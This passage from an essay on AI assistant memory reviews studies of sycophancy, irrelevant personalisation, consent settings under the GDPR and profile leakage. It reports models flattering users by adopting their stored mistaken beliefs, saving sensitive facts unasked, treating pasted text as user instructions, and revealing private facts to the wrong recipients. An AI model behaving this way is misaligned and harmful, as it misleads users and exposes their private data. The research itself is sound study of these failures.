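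*PersonaMem-v3* gives examples of this. A user asks for a hotel, and the answer mentions their earlier interest in facial surgery. Another asks about buying a car and gets a lecture about preparing for next week's presentation. The stored fact is true in both cases, so a test of recall would not detect the error.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest failure rates. It tested 18 models, giving them between four and 16 memories with each question. In 200 of the 500 items, the memories come from a different part of life than the question. The median model failed 53% of these items, while GPT-5.2 failed 4% and a reasoning version of Qwen3 failed 91%. Memories of school and upbringing were especially likely to affect answers about health.

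These rates do not describe everyday use, because the researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. When they shuffled the memories between items, failures became two to twelve times rarer. They also asked each question three times and counted the item as failed if any answer was bad. Under that rule, a 53% failure rate means that between 22% and 53% of single answers were bad. The lower figure applies if every item is equally difficult (1 − (1 − 0.22)³ ≈ 0.53), and the higher one if each item either always fails or never does.

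Another hundred items tested whether models used helpful memories. GPT-4o rarely used irrelevant memories (13% of cases), but it failed to make full use of helpful ones in 53%. Claude Opus 4.5 used irrelevant memories in 18% of cases and failed to make full use of helpful ones in only 2%, so a model can avoid most irrelevant memories and still use the helpful ones.

### How memory increases agreement with the user

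Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Memory lets a user's opinion influence answers beyond the conversation where the user states it. An opinion from March can influence an answer in June, even if the new question does not mention it.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence from real users. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot as they normally would, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

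| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

In three of the five models, a condensed profile increased agreement far more than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information in the profile. In support of this, conversations that contained nothing about the user still raised agreement by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, nine in Gemini 2.5 Pro and five in GPT-4.1 Mini, so some of the effect does not depend on knowing the user.

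Two models explained government policies with and without each student's conversations, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Adding the conversations made no significant difference on its own. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately from them, its explanations matched that student's views more closely, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

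Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, looked for the step in the memory process that causes the problem. They simulated short conversations in which a user holds a mistaken belief about science or medicine, or a moral view that would excuse wrongdoing. They later asked the model about that point and counted how often a model that answered correctly without history switched to the user's wrong answer.

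With the full conversation in its context, GPT-5.2 changed its answer on 5.7% of the moral questions. With only the notes that Mem0 had extracted from the same conversation, it did so on 41.2%. The rate was 34.3% with MemOS and 18.1% with a third system, Zep. On the science questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%, perhaps because training gives a model a firmer basis for checking a claim about chemistry than one about what friends owe each other.

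The notes did this because they recorded what the user believed but not the assistant's objection. When the simulated assistant pushed back harder, Mem0's rate hardly changed, because its notes come mainly from the user's side of the conversation. When the user accepted the correction, the rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Similarly, if the programmer insists that a sorting method is fast and the assistant explains why it isn't, the note may record only that she considers it fast.

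Notes can also lead a model to the correct answer. When the simulated user was right and the model had been wrong, the memory systems corrected 72% to 87% of the moral answers and 38% to 43% of the scientific ones. The user's belief evidently influenced the models whether or not it was true.

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, found the same weakness on questions of fact. In one of their examples, a user recalls learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, and later asks whether it is. Without memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3% of such questions correctly. With seven memory systems, it answered 56.3% to 63.4% correctly, and its rate of following the user's mistake rose from 18.7% to between 32.0% and 42.7%. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) attributes such errors to personal signals becoming entangled with the model's factual knowledge.

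*PersistBench* has 200 items on sycophancy. The median model failed about 98% of them, and the best model, GPT-5.2, failed 59%. The benchmark sorts the stored information into opinions, claims to expertise and beliefs about the user's identity. The average failure rate was between 92% and 95% for each type, too close to the maximum to show which is worst.

GPT-5.1, by contrast, was unaffected in the study by Jain and colleagues. The difference may come from the contents of the memories as well as from the models. The students' profiles came from ordinary use and seldom had much to do with the dilemmas, whereas the memories in the other tests included a planted opinion on the exact point in question. General information about a user seems to make some models more agreeable, while a stored opinion on the question being asked affects nearly all of them.

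### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to warn the model in its instructions, but this has side effects. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only where appropriate, it became better at relying on evidence over a conflicting memory, by 31.6 points with the full conversation in context. It also became 13 to 21 points worse at using memory where it should. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered performance overall, so a user who questions apparent flattery may get a worse answer.

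Another approach changes which memories the model receives or how they are organised. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept every memory but sorted them under headings such as health, finance and employment. In the best version, the sorting model could add its own headings. The table compares this with two filters that Pulipaka and colleagues tried. Both studies used the *PersistBench* items but tested different sets of models, so the changes from baseline are more comparable than the baselines themselves.

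| Remedy | Irrelevant memory used | Sycophantic answers | Useful memory missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting memories under headings | 56% → 47% | 96.5% → about 95% | 23% → 21% |
| Another model selects the memories | 50% → 31% | almost unchanged | 19% → 27% |
| Only memories that closely resemble the question | 50% → 0% | 88% → 14% | 20% → 97% |

The strictest filter nearly eliminates both problems because it removes nearly all the memories, including the useful ones. Sorting the memories has a smaller effect but doesn't reduce their usefulness. It does little about sycophancy, because the model will still find an opinion about medicine filed under "health" when the user asks a medical question. Hannoon and colleagues tested profiles of at most 16 memories, while a real profile may have hundreds.

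Changing what the notes contain reduces sycophancy more than adding a warning does. Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with short summaries that covered both sides of the conversation. On the moral questions, this cut the rate of switching to the user's wrong answer from 41.0% to 12.8%, while a warning cut it only to 26.5%. Recall improved slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. The researchers don't recommend the summaries for real products yet, because they had no way to update old summaries, which would start to contradict new ones.

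A product can also make the model reason about relevance before it answers. The method that Feng and colleagues propose, RP-Reasoner, treats the user's wording as evidence of what the user intended. If i is a possible intention, q the question and m the stored memories, then by Bayes' rule

P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m)

The first factor on the right is how likely a user with a given intention would be to phrase the question this way. To estimate it, the model writes the question that a user with that intention would probably have asked and compares it with the actual question. Someone who wanted drums at bedtime would probably have mentioned drums, so if the user just asks for something to fall asleep to, their preference for strong rhythms probably doesn't apply. The second factor is how plausible the intention is for this user in general. The model ranks the possible intentions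 on both factors and chooses the one with the best combined rank.

This reduced the average severity of errors, on a scale from 0 to 5, from 3.53 to 2.49 on RPEval and from 1.90 to 1.07 on failures collected from a large commercial assistant. Merely reminding the model to judge relevance did not help on RPEval and raised severity to 3.27 on the commercial failures. The method is still far from reliable, since it judged all the preferences correctly in only 24% of the benchmark cases. It also makes the model do extra work before each answer.

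Training on people's judgements would replace these hand-written rules. The scoring model from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of people's clear choices between answers with and without memory. It was right 62.5% of the time using only its memory features and 67.0% using only general features such as length and format. People penalised answers that assumed more about them than their question justified. On the quarter of pairs where the model was most confident, it was right 88.8% of the time. An assistant could therefore write both versions and send the personalised one only when the model is confident that the user would prefer it, though the researchers have not tested this.

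I expect this training to help with irrelevant details but not with sycophancy. A user can tell that a remark about their hobby does not belong in an answer about tax, but is less likely to mark down an answer for agreeing with them. Jain and colleagues note that researchers have often attributed sycophancy to training on people's preferences, because people like answers that affirm them. For questions of fact, someone other than the user has to judge whether memory improved the answer.

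### Which behaviours may differ between users

Even an assistant that used memory accurately would need limits on what memory may change. Few people object to learned differences in tone, length and format. Users can see these differences and undo them with a short request, and two people who get the same information in different styles have no reason to complain of unequal treatment.

A preference for short answers is slightly harder to apply, because a shorter answer leaves something out. *MemSyco-Bench* includes a user who likes concise writing and then asks for a team report with detailed requirements. The report should still meet those requirements, just as the programmer should get her warnings even if she prefers bare code.

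Factual content may differ when a fact about the user changes the question. A diabetic who asks for a dessert recipe needs a different one from someone without diabetes, and both can be right, but whether the Great Wall is visible from space does not depend on who asks. A developer could test for unwarranted differences by asking the same question with several users' profiles and checking whether the claims in the answers agree. Jain and colleagues suggest that a model could detect its own sycophancy in a similar way, by comparing its answer with one written without the user's history. They also hold that answers to well-specified factual questions should not differ in meaning between users.

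OpenAI's published rules draw nearly the same line. They let hints change tone and style but require an explicit instruction to change truthfulness or objectivity. A user may ask for a one-sided speech to practise debating, but the assistant may not infer from past chats that the user likes one-sided answers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic rank who may change a default, but a ranking does not settle whether a habit the assistant inferred from old chats counts as a change the user made.

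OpenAI's rule works only if the assistant can tell an instruction from a guess. Mao and colleagues found that saved notes often give a claim more authority than the user did. If a user once asked for a one-sided speech and the assistant saved this as "prefers one-sided arguments", it may follow that note as an instruction in a conversation about vaccines. A product that lets explicit instructions change these defaults should store the user's own words, with the date and the task they applied to.

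Safety limits are also hard to personalise, because the same information can be appropriate for one person and risky for another. A nurse may need a drug dose that the assistant would normally surround with warnings. But a stored claim to be a nurse is unverified, and *PersistBench* suggests that most models defer to such claims too easily. It seems reasonable to require less evidence from memory for adding caution than for removing it, since a needless warning usually does less harm than a missing one. Still, a user who mentioned an eating disorder years ago may not want to be reminded of it whenever they ask for a recipe.

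The disagreement is sharpest over politics and morals. Jain and colleagues would let an assistant reflect a user's outlook to some degree in personal advice, but they think this is inappropriate in political discussion, where they want it to recognise the user's views and also introduce others. They argue that explaining every issue from the user's side may reinforce the polarisation that people already get from news and social media. When a question has several reasonable answers, they suggest explaining more than one.

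The main objection is that a common default also imposes somebody's values. An assistant that explains immigration policy must have some default, just as a seller must. Jain and colleagues' own data partly support the objection. Without any history, GPT-4.1 Mini's explanations scored 3.22 out of 4 for similarity to the students' political views, and Claude Sonnet 4's scored 2.64, with the same students rating both. The two companies' common defaults were clearly not the same neutral answer, although the gap does not show that either model is biased, since a bland answer may simply please more people.

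The same objection applies to the tests of sycophancy. Jain and colleagues counted users as wrong when Reddit readers had judged them so, on matters such as eating habits, travel and traditions. Someone whose family has different ideas about what relatives owe each other could reasonably say that an assistant that takes their side has understood them. The objection applies less to the moral questions that Bensal and colleagues used, because the source dataset excluded norms that its contributors had marked as controversial.

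I find the objection strong for values and weak for facts. Giving everyone the same account of vaccine safety doesn't impose a company's values the way giving everyone the same view of filial duty does. Even for values, the objection supports letting users make a choice they can see and reverse, not having an assistant infer their politics from old chats and adjust its answers without telling them. Another advantage of a common default is that outsiders can examine it. A journalist who suspects that an assistant slants its answers on immigration can ask it twenty questions and publish the results, but if every user gets a different slant, the results show only how it answers that journalist.

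## Consent to being learned from

A user who doesn't want an assistant to infer her politics from old chats can usually prevent it in the settings. But the company chooses the initial settings, and many people never change a default. For those people, the company's choice determines whether the assistant can use past chats to personalise its default behaviour.

### Settings at first use

The technology site BGR reported that ChatGPT's saved memories were on by default everywhere except the EU, but that report describes the older version of memory. For the current version, OpenAI states the default only for certain healthcare and regulated workplace accounts, where memory is off.

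A separate switch, "Improve the model for everyone", controls whether chats are used for training. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, it is on by default for personal accounts, and turning it off keeps only new conversations out of training. While it is on, OpenAI may also train on saved memories, according to its *Your Year with ChatGPT*.

Claude's memory is on by default for personal accounts and off for Team and Enterprise accounts. A separate setting, off by default, lets Claude save sensitive topics. The first time Claude declines to save something sensitive, it shows a notice that lets the user turn this setting on. Once the setting is on, Claude shows a notice each time it saves something sensitive. Claude never saves some things, including criminal history, immigration status and financial account numbers, even if the user asks.

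Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024) prohibited training on chats unless the user opted in or reported the material, or the chat was flagged for safety review. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) instead required every user to choose whether to allow training. New users choose when they sign up. Existing users saw a pop-up and, after October 8, 2025, had to choose before they could continue using Claude. If users agree, Anthropic keeps their chats for five years; otherwise, a 30-day retention period applies.

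The pop-up resembled the forced choice that Goldstein and colleagues describe, except that a forced choice has no preselected answer. TechCrunch reported at the time that it had a large "Accept" button and a smaller training switch that was already on, so anyone who clicked "Accept" without reading agreed to training. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) accordingly describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes the same setting as something users "choose to allow".

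Gemini's "Keep activity" setting covers both storing chats and training on them. While it is on, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google keeps chats for 18 months unless the user picks another period. It also uses them to develop its models, and human reviewers read some of them. With the setting off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and does not train on them unless the user sends feedback. Memory has a separate switch, which Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* said would be on by default there. The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reported the same for Europe.

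| Personal accounts | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory at first use | On outside the EU, off inside it (older version) | On, but off for sensitive topics | On at its launch in the UK and Europe |
| Training at first use | On | The user chooses at sign-up | On, unless the user turns off "Keep activity" |
| What the user can view and edit | A summary that may omit details; saved memories on some accounts | Every topic file | A summary, where available, and saved instructions |
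| What can outlast a deleted chat | Saved memories | Memories made from the chat | Copies that human reviewers have seen |

### What deleting a chat removes

Suppose the programmer mentions a diagnosis while drafting an e-mail to her manager, then regrets it and deletes the chat. ChatGPT may still have a saved memory of the diagnosis, because it stores saved memories separately from chats. To remove every trace, she would also have to check the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and any connected apps.

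Two of ChatGPT's controls do less than a user might expect. "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a fact without deleting its source, so the fact could in principle still influence an answer that doesn't mention it. "Delete and turn off memory" erases what the memory summary shows but leaves old chats in place. If the user turns memory back on, ChatGPT may build new memories from those chats.

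Deleting a Claude chat used to remove its contents from the memory summary within 24 hours. The redesign made memory easier to read and correct, but deleting a chat now leaves its memories in place until the user deletes them one by one or resets everything. Claude's memory should not contain the programmer's diagnosis unless she has turned on sensitive topics.

Users can stop Gemini from personalising answers with a chat by deleting it. But if a human reviewer has seen the chat, Google keeps that copy for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. If Gemini got a user's diagnosis from an e-mail, deleting the e-mail may take days to have an effect.

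Deleting a chat cannot undo training that has already used it, though Anthropic does not use deleted chats for future training. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, switching training off does not remove a user's data from models already trained or from training runs already started.

Press reports about ChatGPT's memory are partly right. Caswell (2026), in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, reported that users cannot see everything in their profile, and OpenAI's help page confirms this. According to the headline of Rojas (2026), *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*, the memory summary can also survive a deleted chat for 30 more days, but OpenAI's 30-day limits work differently. OpenAI removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, with some exceptions, according to its *Europe privacy policy* (2026). It may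 keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging. If a user turns off "Reference chat history", OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days. Rojas's article quotes the last two limits, which concern memory, correctly, but its headline is too optimistic about saved memories, which can last until the user deletes them.

### Four permissions

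Facebook's Beacon programme of 2007 shows what happens when one answer has to cover several permissions. Partner sites told Facebook what a member had bought, and Facebook told the member's friends unless the member declined in a small notice. Facebook later made publication opt-in, but partner sites could still send it the purchases of members who had declined. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised that Facebook would not store them.

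A company that runs an AI assistant needs up to four permissions from a user. A programmer, for example, might let the company store her chats so that she can find last month's script again. She might let it infer things about her from those chats, such as how experienced she is. She might let those inferences change the assistant's answers. And she might let the company train future models on what she wrote.

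A company can store a user's chats, draw inferences about her from them, use those inferences to change the assistant's answers, and train models on the chats. She could reasonably accept some of these and refuse others. A stored chat contains only what she and the assistant wrote, while an inference may be something she never said and would deny. Using inferences to change answers benefits her, whereas training mostly benefits the company and its other users. Training is also the hardest to reverse, because she can delete her chats and profile but cannot remove her sentences from a model already trained on them.

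The permissions depend on one another, which limits how many switches they need. Inference and training both require the company to store chats, at least briefly, and an inference has to exist before it can change an answer. Of the 16 possible combinations of yes and no, these conditions leave seven. Two of the seven allow the company to draw inferences that never change an answer, which is no use to the programmer. Five sensible combinations remain:

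- no storage
- storage only
- storage and training
- storage and personalised answers
- everything

A single switch offers only the first and last of the five options, so offering all five takes three switches, for storage, personalisation and training. One switch can cover both making inferences about the user and acting on them, provided the user can see what the assistant has inferred. Claude's topic files meet that condition better than ChatGPT's partial summary does.

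ChatGPT and Claude separate memory from training, so they can remember a user without training future models on her chats. Gemini makes this difficult because its memory draws on the chats in a user's saved activity, and new chats are saved there only while "Keep activity" is on. That setting also permits training. A user who turns it off to refuse training can still write instructions for Gemini, but Gemini cannot learn her habits from new chats. She also loses access to some connected apps, including Google Workspace.

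### What counts as consent in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has largely kept, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative act. The regulation's preamble rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to Planet49, an online lottery company that had pre-ticked a consent box for cookies.

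The rule makes sense because someone who leaves a box ticked may agree, may not have noticed it, or may not have understood it, and the company's records look the same in each case. Silence after ten long answers is similarly weak evidence that a user likes them. Consent must also be specific, so a company should normally ask separately about separate purposes. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

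A company therefore cannot switch memory on and treat a user's failure to switch it off as consent. Google says it relies on consent for Memory in the EU and the UK, yet it launched Memory there on by default. That consent is valid only if users agree in some other way, such as by pressing a button on an introductory screen, and merely starting to use Gemini does not count.

Consent is one of several legal grounds for processing personal data. A company may also process data that it needs to perform a contract with the user, or to pursue a legitimate interest that the user's own interests do not outweigh. OpenAI and Google rely on legitimate interest for training, according to OpenAI's European policy and Google's notice.

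| Use of the user's data | OpenAI | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | Contract | Contract |
| Personalising answers | Contract where necessary, as with custom instructions; otherwise legitimate interests | Consent for Memory; legitimate interests for some uses of past conversations |
| Training models | Legitimate interests | Legitimate interests |
| Personalising advertisements | Consent | Google does not use Gemini chats for advertisements |

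In Europe, OpenAI therefore asks for consent before using past chats to choose an advertisement, but not before using the same chats to shape an answer. This difference in how purposes are treated is another reason why one switch cannot cover everything.

The contract ground for processing personal data fits a rule the user wrote, because the company cannot follow "reply with code only" without processing it. It fits defaults inferred from past interactions less well. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that processing must be objectively indispensable to the contract. It doubted that personalised content met this test, since a social network could offer an equivalent service without personalisation. Similarly, an assistant can answer questions without remembering the user.

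Legitimate interests are a better fit, but the company must have a lawful interest, show that it could not achieve the same thing with less data, and weigh its interest against the user's. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gave a conversational assistant as an example of a legitimate interest in a December 2024 opinion on AI models. It also said that the outcome depends partly on what users reasonably expect. Someone who asks for shorter answers probably expects the assistant to remember that, but may not expect it to work out her income from her questions about rent. Users can object to processing based on legitimate interests, and they have separate rights to see, correct, erase and transfer their data.

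The GDPR sets stricter rules for some data, including data about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. A company may process such data only under one of a short list of exceptions, which does not include contract or legitimate interests. A consumer assistant normally has to rely on explicit consent. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the protection extends to data that reveal such facts indirectly, as a spouse's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. A note that a user wants recipes for Ramadan is therefore probably covered, even if her profile does not contain the word "Muslim".

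Anthropic's separate switch for sensitive topics fits this rule well. Google tells users that Gemini may use sensitive information from their chats when Memory is on, so in Europe users' consent to Memory has to be explicit enough to cover health and religion. *Your Year with ChatGPT* describes ChatGPT as trained not to remember health details unless asked, but OpenAI's current help page warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. Training protects users less than a switch does, because the model can make mistakes.

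The GDPR also requires data protection by default. Unless the user acts, a company may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose, which limits how much data it collects and how long it keeps that data. Whether memory must be off by default depends on how the company defines the purpose. Last year's chats are mostly unnecessary for answering today's question about Rust, but essential for running an assistant that knows its user. A broad enough definition would make the rule meaningless. The narrower one seems better, since the assistant works without memory and a user can turn memory on in seconds.

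In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly because Luka had not identified a legal basis for its data processing. The authority treated training the chatbot as a separate matter from running it, and opened another inquiry into how Luka trained its model. The case is only indirectly relevant to memory, because the authority did not decide whether a chatbot's memory may be on by default.

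### Whether telling people weakens the default

Consent has to be informed, so companies explain their settings. But experiments suggest that a clear notice does not solve much of the problem, because people still tend to follow a default they know about.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, had people fill in a hypothetical directive for their end-of-life medical care. The form's default favoured either prolonging life or relieving discomfort. The researchers told some participants about the default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The default still affected choices in both groups.

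In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues ran an experiment with real money in which participants could give part of their payment to climate protection. The screen suggested an amount by default, which raised contributions. Telling participants that the default might influence them, telling them its purpose, or both did not significantly change its effect.

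Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, found that people judged a disclosed default to be fairer than an undisclosed one but followed it about as much. Asking people to spell out their own preferences before choosing weakened the default's effect. This fits Smith and colleagues' condition for a harmless default, because people learn from a notice that a default influences them but not how to overcome that influence.

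None of these experiments tested memory settings, and people may care more about a permanent record of their chats than about a small donation. Even so, the experiments give little reason to expect that a "Memory is on" banner would lead many people to reconsider. A company that wanted users to think about the choice could ask what they would like an assistant to remember and forget before showing them the switch.

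### Why a protective default may not hold

Regulators could instead require memory and training to be off by default. In *When Nudges Fail* (2013), the legal scholar Lauren Willis argues that such defaults are often "slippery", because companies can persuade people to change them.

Her main example is bank overdrafts in the United States. In 2010 a new rule barred banks from charging overdraft fees on cash-machine withdrawals and one-off card payments unless the customer had opted in. Banks that stood to lose a lot of fee income campaigned hard to get customers to opt in. They made it easy to do, and they used loss aversion against the legal default by warning customers not to lose their overdraft "protection". Many of those who opted in were frequent overdrafters, who had the most to gain from not doing so.

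Willis concludes that customers will opt out of a protective default when companies have a motive to oppose it and access to the customers, and when customers find the decision confusing and are unsure what they want. These conditions plausibly all hold for AI assistants. Companies want training data and loyal users. They have the user's attention many times a day and can bring up the setting through the assistant. Memory settings are confusing, and few people have firm views on whether an assistant should infer their level of expertise.

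Claude's notice about sensitive topics shows how hard it is to tell persuasion from help. It appears when a user has just mentioned something sensitive, which is when she can best judge whether remembering it would be useful, but she may also be upset or in a hurry. People who discuss their health most often are the most likely to see the notice, and they have the most to lose if their profile leaks. Still, a single notice is mild pressure compared with a bank's campaign of letters and calls.

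Willis proposes regulating substance as well as defaults. Anthropic's list of things that Claude never saves is a voluntary rule of this kind. Users can't be persuaded to turn off the protection, because there is no setting for it. The rule inconveniences people with a good reason to want an exception, such as an immigrant who has to explain his visa status in every new chat about work.

### The case for remembering without asking

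The argument for opt-out memory is that asking permission for each memory would interrupt users constantly. One audit found that the system itself had initiated 96% of the memories examined. Faced with so many requests, users would soon click "yes" without reading, and their consent would mean little.

Many users also want an assistant to remember them. When announcing its current memory feature, Anthropic defended the option to save sensitive topics as useful for people who are tired of explaining them again, such as someone with a gluten allergy who plans meals every week. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user describes the old list of notes as a "lightweight configuration layer" and a big part of why they chose ChatGPT over Claude. This user wanted ChatGPT to remember them through notes they had written and could check, so people who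 want memory don't always want the assistant to infer things about them.

Suppose that 70% of users want memory, 30% don't, and 80% of each group never change the setting. If memory is on by default (opt-out), 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of all users have it against their wishes. If it is off by default (opt-in), 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% go without memory they want. Opt-out is then better unless having unwanted memory is more than 56/24, or about 2.3, times as bad as lacking wanted memory.

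The numbers are invented, but their ratio shows why one default cannot suit every kind of information. An unwanted memory of someone's preferred answer length does almost no harm, so the case for opt-out is strong. An unwanted record of an abortion or a bankruptcy could easily be a hundred times worse than having to mention it again. Anthropic's defaults, with ordinary memory on and sensitive topics off, follow this logic. An opt-out default suits training poorly, because a user who leaves training off misses very little herself, while one who leaves it on by accident cannot undo the training.

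In Europe this argument helps a company that relies on legitimate interests, but a user's inaction still does not count as consent. Asking once, at a good moment, would avoid most of the burden. Once the programmer has asked for bare code in three separate conversations, the assistant could offer to keep providing it in new ones. She would know by then what she was agreeing to, and saying "yes" would be a clear affirmative act. Her consent would cover that preference and its use in later answers, but the company would still have to ask her separately about training.

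## What the stored profile contains and where it can leak

A programmer who lets her assistant remember that she likes bare code has agreed to store one short note. The product usually keeps that note in a profile with others about her job, health or family. The privacy risk of storing her preference therefore depends on what else the profile contains and who might see it.

### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

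The most detailed evidence from real profiles comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The participants requested their data from OpenAI under the GDPR and donated their chat records. Each saved memory appears in these records as a message to an internal tool called "bio", so the researchers could trace it to the user message that prompted it. They found 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 participants.

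Only 84 of these memories (4%) followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT created the other 96% without any request that the researchers could detect. The true share of requests may be somewhat higher, because the phrases listed in the paper are all English, although most participants lived in Europe, and they miss requests such as "from now on, call me Sam".

GPT-4o then labelled the contents, using the GDPR's definitions for the first two categories.

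| Content | Share of memories | Share of the 65 people with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 28% | 91% |
| Special categories, such as health or religion | 7% | 54% |
| Psychological information | 52% | 97% |

Health was the most common special category, and 35% of participants had at least one memory about it, despite training meant to stop ChatGPT from saving such details unless asked.

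The 28% figure would be higher under EU law, which treats any information about an identifiable person as personal data. That covers nearly every memory in a named account. GPT-4o seems to have picked out memories that are identifying on their own, such as those that include a name. Its labels are also rough. When two researchers labelled 100 of the memories by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model 74% of the time. A workshop version of the study, by Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), reports 73% agreement with the model. At that level of agreement, the true share of special-category memories could easily be well above or below 7%.

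The psychological label was more reliable (93% agreement) but very broad. It covers emotions, beliefs, intentions and desires, and desires made up 73% of it. Because desires include preferences, "prefers short answers" would probably get this label. Other entries were far more intimate. One recorded that a user felt lonely despite having friends and family, and another that a user relied on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors.

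On average, about 84% of the words in a memory also appeared somewhere in the user's history, which included ChatGPT's own earlier notes. The paper's abstract presents this word overlap as the share of memories directly grounded in what users had said. In a second test, which is easier to interpret, GPT-4o judged that users had stated 77% of the memories directly or in other words. It rated 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In one weakly supported memory, ChatGPT noted that a user liked Nirvana after the user asked for similar bands. Some of the low-rated memories may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o did not see. The profiles were thus mostly accurate, which helps personalisation but makes a leak more damaging.

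The participants do not represent all users. Each had at least 100 conversations, 58 of the 80 were men, two thirds were under 35, and all were willing to share their chats with strangers. The study covers ChatGPT's saved notes but not the newer background synthesis, which reviews whole conversations. To see what a more thorough system might store, the researchers trained other models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking and ran them on about 13,600 messages. The share of notes with personal data rose to 32–35%, partly because the researchers had first removed most messages without personal details.

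In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested more recent products in June and July 2026. They opened free accounts for two invented people and mentioned about 83 personal facts for each in ordinary chats. They then deleted the chats, left the saved memory in place and asked about each fact. ChatGPT had kept 81% of the facts but showed only 40% in its settings. Claude had kept 31% and showed 25%. Gemini had kept 34% and showed none, though Google has since introduced its memory summary.

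Copilot and Claude stored more facts when a user pasted in an e-mail or document that happened to contain words such as "remember". The share of facts stored rose from 40% to 65% for Copilot and from 31% to 47% for Claude. An assistant can therefore mistake a sentence in a pasted document for an instruction from the user.

### The right fact for the wrong person

A profile can cause harm even if no outsider opens it, because assistants also write to other people on the user's behalf. The usual way to judge such cases is contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information stays subject to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) lists five things that define those norms: the type of information, the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, and the transmission principle (the terms on which it is passed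 on, such as confidentiality). A patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her depression, but telling her employer would break the terms on which she shared it.

By this standard, no fact is private or public in itself, so a list of sensitive topics can only partly protect users. For example, a salary belongs in a loan application but usually not in an e-mail to a neighbour. An assistant's memory makes it hard to keep facts in their appropriate contexts because it combines facts from medical, work and home settings in one text, often without recording where each came from.

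In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can still tell these settings apart. They invented ten people with about 147 facts each and had models write messages for them, such as a loan application to a bank or a request to a landlord. GPT-5 labelled which facts each message needed and which were inappropriate, answering as three characters with strict, moderate and relaxed views on privacy. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. On average, a message needed seven facts, and 84 were inappropriate. Each model wrote every message five times.

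| Model | Inappropriate facts revealed at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

In some cases, models disclosed a divorce case number to a human resources department, a suspended nursing licence to a landlord, and a customer's weight loss to a loan officer.

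The first column counts a fact as leaked if the model revealed it even once in any message where it did not belong, so GPT-5's 25.1% does not mean that it revealed a quarter of the facts in each message. The average fact was inappropriate in about 26 tasks, which gave it 130 chances to leak over five attempts at each task. Even a 0.2% chance each time adds up to a 23% chance of leaking at least once. GPT-5's measured rate grew in the same way, from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40 tasks with one attempt each, and to 25.1% with five attempts each. The result is still worrying, because someone who uses an assistant for years will send far more than 130 messages, and recipients cannot forget a fact on request.

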